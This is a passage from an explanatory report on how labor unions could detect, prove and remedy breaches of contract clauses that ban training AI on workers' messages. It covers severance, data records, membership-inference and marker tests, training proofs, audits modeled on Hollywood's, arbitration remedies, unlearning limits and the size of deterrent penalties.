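### Paying for the lost job instead

The dockworkers' agreement paid workers for losing work to machines, not for their data. The Culinary Workers Union won similar payments for Las Vegas casino workers in 2023. Under its contracts, a worker who loses her job to technology receives $2,000 for each year of service. The union also won advance notice of new technology, according to Bloomberg Government.

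A worker with eight years of service would get $16,000 in severance, about 27 times the $588 from the Spirit calculation. She would get it even if the casino bought a system trained entirely on other people's work. A data payment would go only to workers who were recorded, whether or not they lost their jobs. But severance doesn't protect privacy, so workers whose messages contain private details also need limits on how their data is used.

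Displacement pay can be hard to claim because workers may have to prove why they lost their jobs. A shop could introduce an AI agent to handle refunds in January, stop replacing clerks who leave, and dismiss the last 20 in December, citing "restructuring". If the severance clause covers only jobs lost to technology, the clerks would have to show that the agent caused their dismissal. The union could avoid much of this dispute by asking for severance in any layoff within, say, two years of the agent's introduction, whatever reason the employer gives.

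A severance clause can't help workers without a contract. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run a public system of jobless benefits and retraining, which would also bring unions into contact with nonunion workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests a tax on AI companies that could pay for retraining displaced workers. Companies that pay the people who supplied their data could be exempt. The tax would apply even to developers that have no agreement with a union. The exemption would need a minimum payment, because otherwise a company could avoid the tax by paying each worker a dollar.

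## How a breach could be detected, proved and remedied

Suppose the refund clerks' union wins a clause banning "training on unit members' work messages without consent". A clerk can spot underpayment on her pay slip, but she would have no reason to suspect that her employer had given her messages to an AI developer, because the originals would stay in the chat system and her pay wouldn't change. The union would mostly have to prove a breach from the employer's and developer's records, because tests on a finished model can rarely show that it learned from a particular message.

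### From the chat system to the deployed model

If the clerks write to each other on a commercial chat service and their employer has hired a vendor to build a refund agent, a record at each step could help show that the messages stayed out of the agent's training.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | How it could be missing or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Settings of the chat service and any screen recorder, with a history of changes | Employer and software supplier | A screenshot shows the settings on one day only |
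| Storage | Data inventory, a list of every dataset with its source, copies and permitted uses | Employer | The list omits backups or an analyst's private copy |
| Transfer | Vendor contracts, export logs and invoices | Employer and vendor | A vendor with access to the chat service can copy messages without a formal export |
| Training | Training manifest, a list of the files used in each training run | Vendor | The manifest names a folder but not its contents, or the vendor wrote it afterwards |
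| Deletion | Log of deleted files, with dates and locations | Employer and vendor | The log covers the main server but not the backups |
| Deployment | Record linking the agent in use to a particular training run | Vendor | The vendor updates the agent but not the record |

The data inventory matters most, because staff rely on it to decide what they may export. Suppose an analyst copies a year of the clerks' chats to study complaints and saves them as "complaints_2026". The inventory lists the file as customer data, the export log shows that it went to the vendor, and the training manifest names it correctly. The employer has broken the clause, but the records all agree, so an auditor would discover the breach only by opening the file.

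Auditors can trace files more easily with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one letter in the file changes the hash. If the employer records the hash of each file it exports and the vendor records the hash of each file it trains on, an auditor can compare the lists without reading anyone's messages. But removing names from the chats also changes the hash, so the vendor must record which new file came from which old one.

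The employer also needs a dated list of the clerks who consented and the uses they accepted. Without it, an auditor who finds a clerk's messages in the training data can't tell whether she had agreed.

Even complete records may not settle what the clause covers. The vendor could have another AI model invent chats based on the real ones, then train the refund agent only on the invented chats. The manifest would list only invented text, and the employer could argue that nobody had trained on "work messages".

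### Testing the model from outside

Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. Most tests measure the probability the model assigns to the words, which tends to be slightly higher for text it was trained on. These tests are harder to apply to a message like "refund approved, thanks" because any model would assign it a high probability.

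*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. It used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public, so the right answers were known. Each test's score was how often it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The best tests averaged 0.68.

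The tests became less reliable when the two groups of texts also differed in other ways. Some scores moved by as much as 0.42. If the clerks' union compared chats from 2024 with chats written after the vendor finished training, a test might only detect that the newer chats mention a new product.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They repeated a late stage of training for a small OLMo 2 model and inserted thousands of documents, choosing one from each matched pair by coin flip. They then compared it with a model trained the same way without those documents. No outside investigator would have such a close comparison. Even so, when they set a standard test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. A refined test with separate thresholds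 for different kinds of documents identified 31.4%.

A test with this 3.8% detection rate would produce poor evidence for an arbitration. Suppose the union tests 10,000 messages and the vendor used 1,000 of them. The test would correctly flag 38 messages and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so about 70% of the flags would be wrong. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that such error rates describe average performance and do not guarantee that any individual finding is correct.

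Tests work better on a whole archive than on a single document because weak evidence from many documents adds up. In their experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier published version of the model for comparison.

The clerks' union would struggle to run this test. It would need a comparison model close to the vendor's and similar messages that it knew the vendor hadn't used. Chat messages are also much shorter than most documents in the experiment, so each would probably provide less evidence. *Winter Soldier* (2025) adds that membership tests require impractical access to a model, such as its internal weights or raw probability scores. The union wouldn't have that access if it could only type questions to the refund agent.

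### Planting marker texts

A marker text is an invented passage planted in an archive to test whether a model is later trained on it. Suppose an administrator writes 1,000 similar sentences about refund rules that don't exist, such as "teal vouchers expire after the ninth parcel". She adds one, chosen at random, to the clerks' archive and keeps the rest secret. Later she measures the probability the vendor's model assigns to each sentence. If the model wasn't trained on the planted sentence, that sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Ordinary messages have no such set of unused sentences to compare them with.

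Repeating the marker makes it easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues could identify most research papers, with a 1% false-positive rate, once the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. A one-line marker might need more repetitions. But developers often filter out duplicates and odd text, so failing to find a marker doesn't prove that the vendor didn't use the archive.

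A positive result is strong evidence that the marker reached the model's training data, but it doesn't show who supplied the marker or how many real messages came with it. The administrator could put a different marker in each copy that the employer exports, which would help identify the copy the developer used.

Employers have good reason to worry about false accusations. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) warns that a disgruntled author could plant text that makes a membership test give a false positive. Clerks who secretly added fake refund rules could also mislead colleagues and face discipline. The contract should therefore let a neutral administrator choose the markers, put them where no one will act on them and keep a sealed record.

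### Proof of training data

Developers could instead produce evidence while they train. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes software that records a fingerprint of the model before and after every update, along with a fingerprint of the data used. The software then repeats a random selection of updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. Someone can later check whether a particular text was used or left out.

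The scheme had fairly low overhead at the sizes tested. For a model with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%, but many commercial models are far larger. The practical version assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the program that signs the records, even though that program runs on the developer's own machines. The most complete check requires access to the training data, which a vendor would probably give only to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

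Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, could reduce the need for that access. In one system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to its dataset and model, proves that it trained the model on that dataset, and later answers an auditor's questions about the data. According to the survey, training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it runs for a long time and each step depends on earlier ones. Liu and Sharma consider existing methods of this kind too slow for practical use.

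*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that developers commit to their data before training begins. That would prevent the vendor from writing a manifest that suits its case after the union files a grievance. But if a file were mislabeled, the vendor could prove that it trained on "complaints_2026" without anyone realizing that the file contained the clerks' chats. An exact search might also miss messages in which the vendor had replaced the names.

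### Lessons from Hollywood's audits

An auditor with access to the company can combine these methods, for example by opening suspicious files and checking whether the manifest matches the vendor's storage. A union's legal right to relevant information is less useful here, because the employer may not have the vendor's records.

Hollywood studios help pay for checks on themselves through the Tri-Guild Audit Program, which the Writers Guild, SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild of America use to audit residuals. In the 2026 agreement published by the Writers Guild, the studios renewed their funding for the length of the contract, on condition that all three unions continue to contribute. Joint funding makes it harder for either side to dismiss the auditors as the other's agents, but the studios' obligation could lapse if one union stopped paying.

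The audits can lead to a joint arbitration if all three unions agree. Under the 2014 contract, which WGA also published, either side could request documents before the hearing. The unions together paid half the arbitrator's fee, and the company paid the other half. The hearings were closed, and everyone involved had to keep business records confidential.

Residuals are valuable enough to justify this effort. The DGA, which uses data feeds and computer systems to find missing payments, reports that its members received about $300 million in residuals in 2016. *Contract Enforcement Paid Writers Millions in 2021* (WGA, 2022) reports that the legal department of the Writers Guild's western branch collected more than $18 million that year, including pay, residuals and benefit contributions. That total isn't limited to money found in audits.

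A training set is harder to audit than a ledger of residuals. When a studio sells a film to a broadcaster, both companies record the payment, and an auditor can compare their figures. Copying a chat archive may not involve a payment, and the files don't have to add up to any total. The 2026 writers' contract requires major studios to report several kinds of revenue separately, which the WGA expects to help with enforcement. A vendor could similarly divide its training data into categories, but an auditor would still have to check what was in them.

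Sampling is also less useful for training data than for payments. An auditor who finds errors in 5% of a sample of payments can estimate the total underpayment. But if one training file in 10,000 contains clerks' messages, a random sample of 1,000 files has about a 90% chance of missing all of them. The auditor therefore needs permission to search the entire training set.

Employers and vendors will object that such access exposes customers' details and trade secrets. The auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and tell the union only whether the search found members' messages, how many it found and what the vendor did with them. To protect the auditor's independence, the employer and the union should choose the auditor together, much as Spirit's unions had a say in choosing the assessor. Neither should be able to dismiss the auditor without the other's consent, and the auditor shouldn't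 do other work for the employer or vendor.

Only an audit before the first training run can prevent a breach rather than just find it. After that, it would be reasonable to audit every year and whenever the employer hires a new vendor. A small employer might not be able to afford this, but several could share an auditor, much as the studios do.

### What an arbitrator could order

In *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel* (1960), the Supreme Court gave arbitrators flexibility in choosing remedies but required them to base their awards on the contract. A union that wants an unusual remedy should therefore write it into the clause.

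The easiest remedy to obtain is an order to stop supplying messages, but the refund agent could stay in use unless the order also covered existing models. Politico's journalists got two AI products withdrawn, but only after months of negotiation over the remedy.

Back pay is as poor a fit here as at the National Labor Relations Board, because copying messages does not reduce the clerks' wages. If the agent later replaced some clerks, they could claim lost pay, but the union would have to prove that the messages contributed to the layoffs. The vendor could reply that it would have built the agent with other data anyway.

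The contract could avoid that argument by fixing damages in advance at, say, $1,000 for each clerk whose messages the vendor used. Courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum if it looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of harm, so the union should be able to explain how it chose the figure. It could reasonably start from data prices or the cost of hiring people to write similar messages.

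Arbitrators can also value something a company never sold to an outsider. Netflix makes some of its own films, so writers' residuals may depend on an estimated license fee. In 2022 the Writers Guild took a dispute over those estimates to arbitration. The union expected the ruling to give 216 writers $20 million more than they would have received under the terms of Netflix's deals with two other unions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arbitrator rules in favor of WGA, Netflix pays millions more in residuals* (2022). An employer that trained its own model on staff messages could face a similar calculation, but only if the contract entitled workers to payment.

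The writers' contract also offers a model for non-monetary remedies. In disputes over writing credits, the 2014 text published by the WGA let an arbitrator award damages and order a company to withdraw advertisements or redo a film's titles. An AI clause could similarly let an arbitrator order an employer to withdraw an agent and have it rebuilt.

### Deleting the data and the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which had allegedly misled users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data that its Kurbo app had collected from children.

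These orders are useful precedents, but they came from settlements with a government agency enforcing consumer and children's privacy laws, and an arbitrator doesn't have that authority. Deletion would also be much harder to justify if the clerks' messages were a tiny part of the data used to train a general chatbot. The vendor could fairly object to destroying a model used by millions of people because of one company's refund chats.

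A narrower order could require machine unlearning, a group of methods that try to remove the effect of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. The results may not last. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding undid much of the change.

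Continuing to train a model doesn't reliably remove the data either. After Banaei and colleagues put their model through its developer's full post-training process, which teaches a model to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained. An arbitrator would also find it hard to confirm that unlearning had worked, because outside tests are unreliable for detecting whether a model was trained on particular data and would also be unreliable for detecting whether that data had been removed.

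Retraining without the messages is more dependable, but the amount of training to be repeated depends on when the vendor used them. OLMo 2's small model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in its main stage and 50 billion in the next. A vendor that added the messages to such a model only in the later stage could return to the version saved before that stage and repeat about 1% of the training. If the messages were in the main stage, it might have to restart training from the beginning. The clause should therefore require the vendor to save a version of the model before it uses any workplace data.

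### Vendors that did not sign the contract

An arbitrator generally can't order a vendor to delete a model if the vendor never agreed to the arbitration. But the arbitrator can order the employer to stop using the vendor's agent, to demand deletion under its contract with the vendor, and to pay damages if the vendor refuses. If the employer sold the messages without keeping any right to demand deletion, the union may get only money.

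The FTC faced a similar problem when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition irresponsibly. Under a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to delete its images and the algorithms developed with them, and tell third parties to do the same. The order bound Rite Aid, so its effect on the third parties depended largely on whether they complied.

Hollywood unions deal with this by having distributors sign an agreement to take on some of the producer's obligations. Contract language published by the DGA lets the union examine a distributor's books and charges interest of 1% a month on late residuals. If a distributor won't sign, the producer may have to set money aside, according to SAG-AFTRA's *What Is a Residuals Reserve?*. The clerks' employer could likewise agree not to share messages until the vendor accepts the training limits, audits and arbitration. The vendor might charge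 more for accepting these terms, but the employer would know the cost before handing over the data.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an employer can gain $10 million by breaking the clause and has a 10% chance of being caught. A $20 million penalty sounds severe, but its expected cost is only $2 million. To deter an employer that considers only the money, the penalty *F* multiplied by the chance of detection *p* must exceed the gain *G*:

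*p* × *F* > *G*

With these figures, *F* must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.10, or $100 million, including any part of the gain that the employer has to give back. The 0.10 is the chance that the union both finds the breach and proves it. If the union discovers one breach in five and wins half of those cases, the chance is 10%.

| Chance of finding and proving a breach | Penalty needed to offset a $10 million gain |
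|---|---|
| 10% | More than $100 million |
| 25% | More than $40 million |
| 50% | More than $20 million |
| 90% | More than about $11.1 million |

With a 10% chance of detection, the $100,000 maximum penalty for 200 clerks under California's failed bill would deter only gains below $10,000.

The calculation leaves out lawyers' fees, bad publicity and the risk of losing good staff, which also discourage breaches. Even so, a court is unlikely to accept a $100 million payment for clerks whose provable losses are small. The union would do better to use its bargaining power to secure audits, because raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by four-fifths.

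### The minimum elements of an auditable clause

The closest existing clause is perhaps the training ban in SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract. SAG-AFTRA also reports an initiative to develop automated monitoring of where commercials run. Such a service could find an unauthorized broadcast, but a private training run leaves nothing to broadcast. To make their ban enforceable, the clerks would need at least these terms:

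- The ban covers copies, summaries and invented text based on the messages, as well as their use in testing or guiding an AI system.
- The employer keeps a data inventory and a dated consent list, and records the hash of every export.
- No vendor receives messages until it agrees in writing to the same limits, audits and arbitration.
- The vendor commits to a training manifest before each run and saves a version of the model from before it used any workplace data.
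- A jointly chosen auditor may search the full training set, inspect deletion logs and plant marker texts.
- The employer and the union share the auditor's regular costs for the whole contract, but the employer pays for any audit that finds a breach.
- If a required record is missing, the employer must prove that nobody used the messages.
- The deadline for filing a grievance runs from the auditor's report, not from a training run that the union couldn't have known about.
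- The arbitrator may award a fixed payment and order the employer to stop using the agent, delete the data and have the model retrained.
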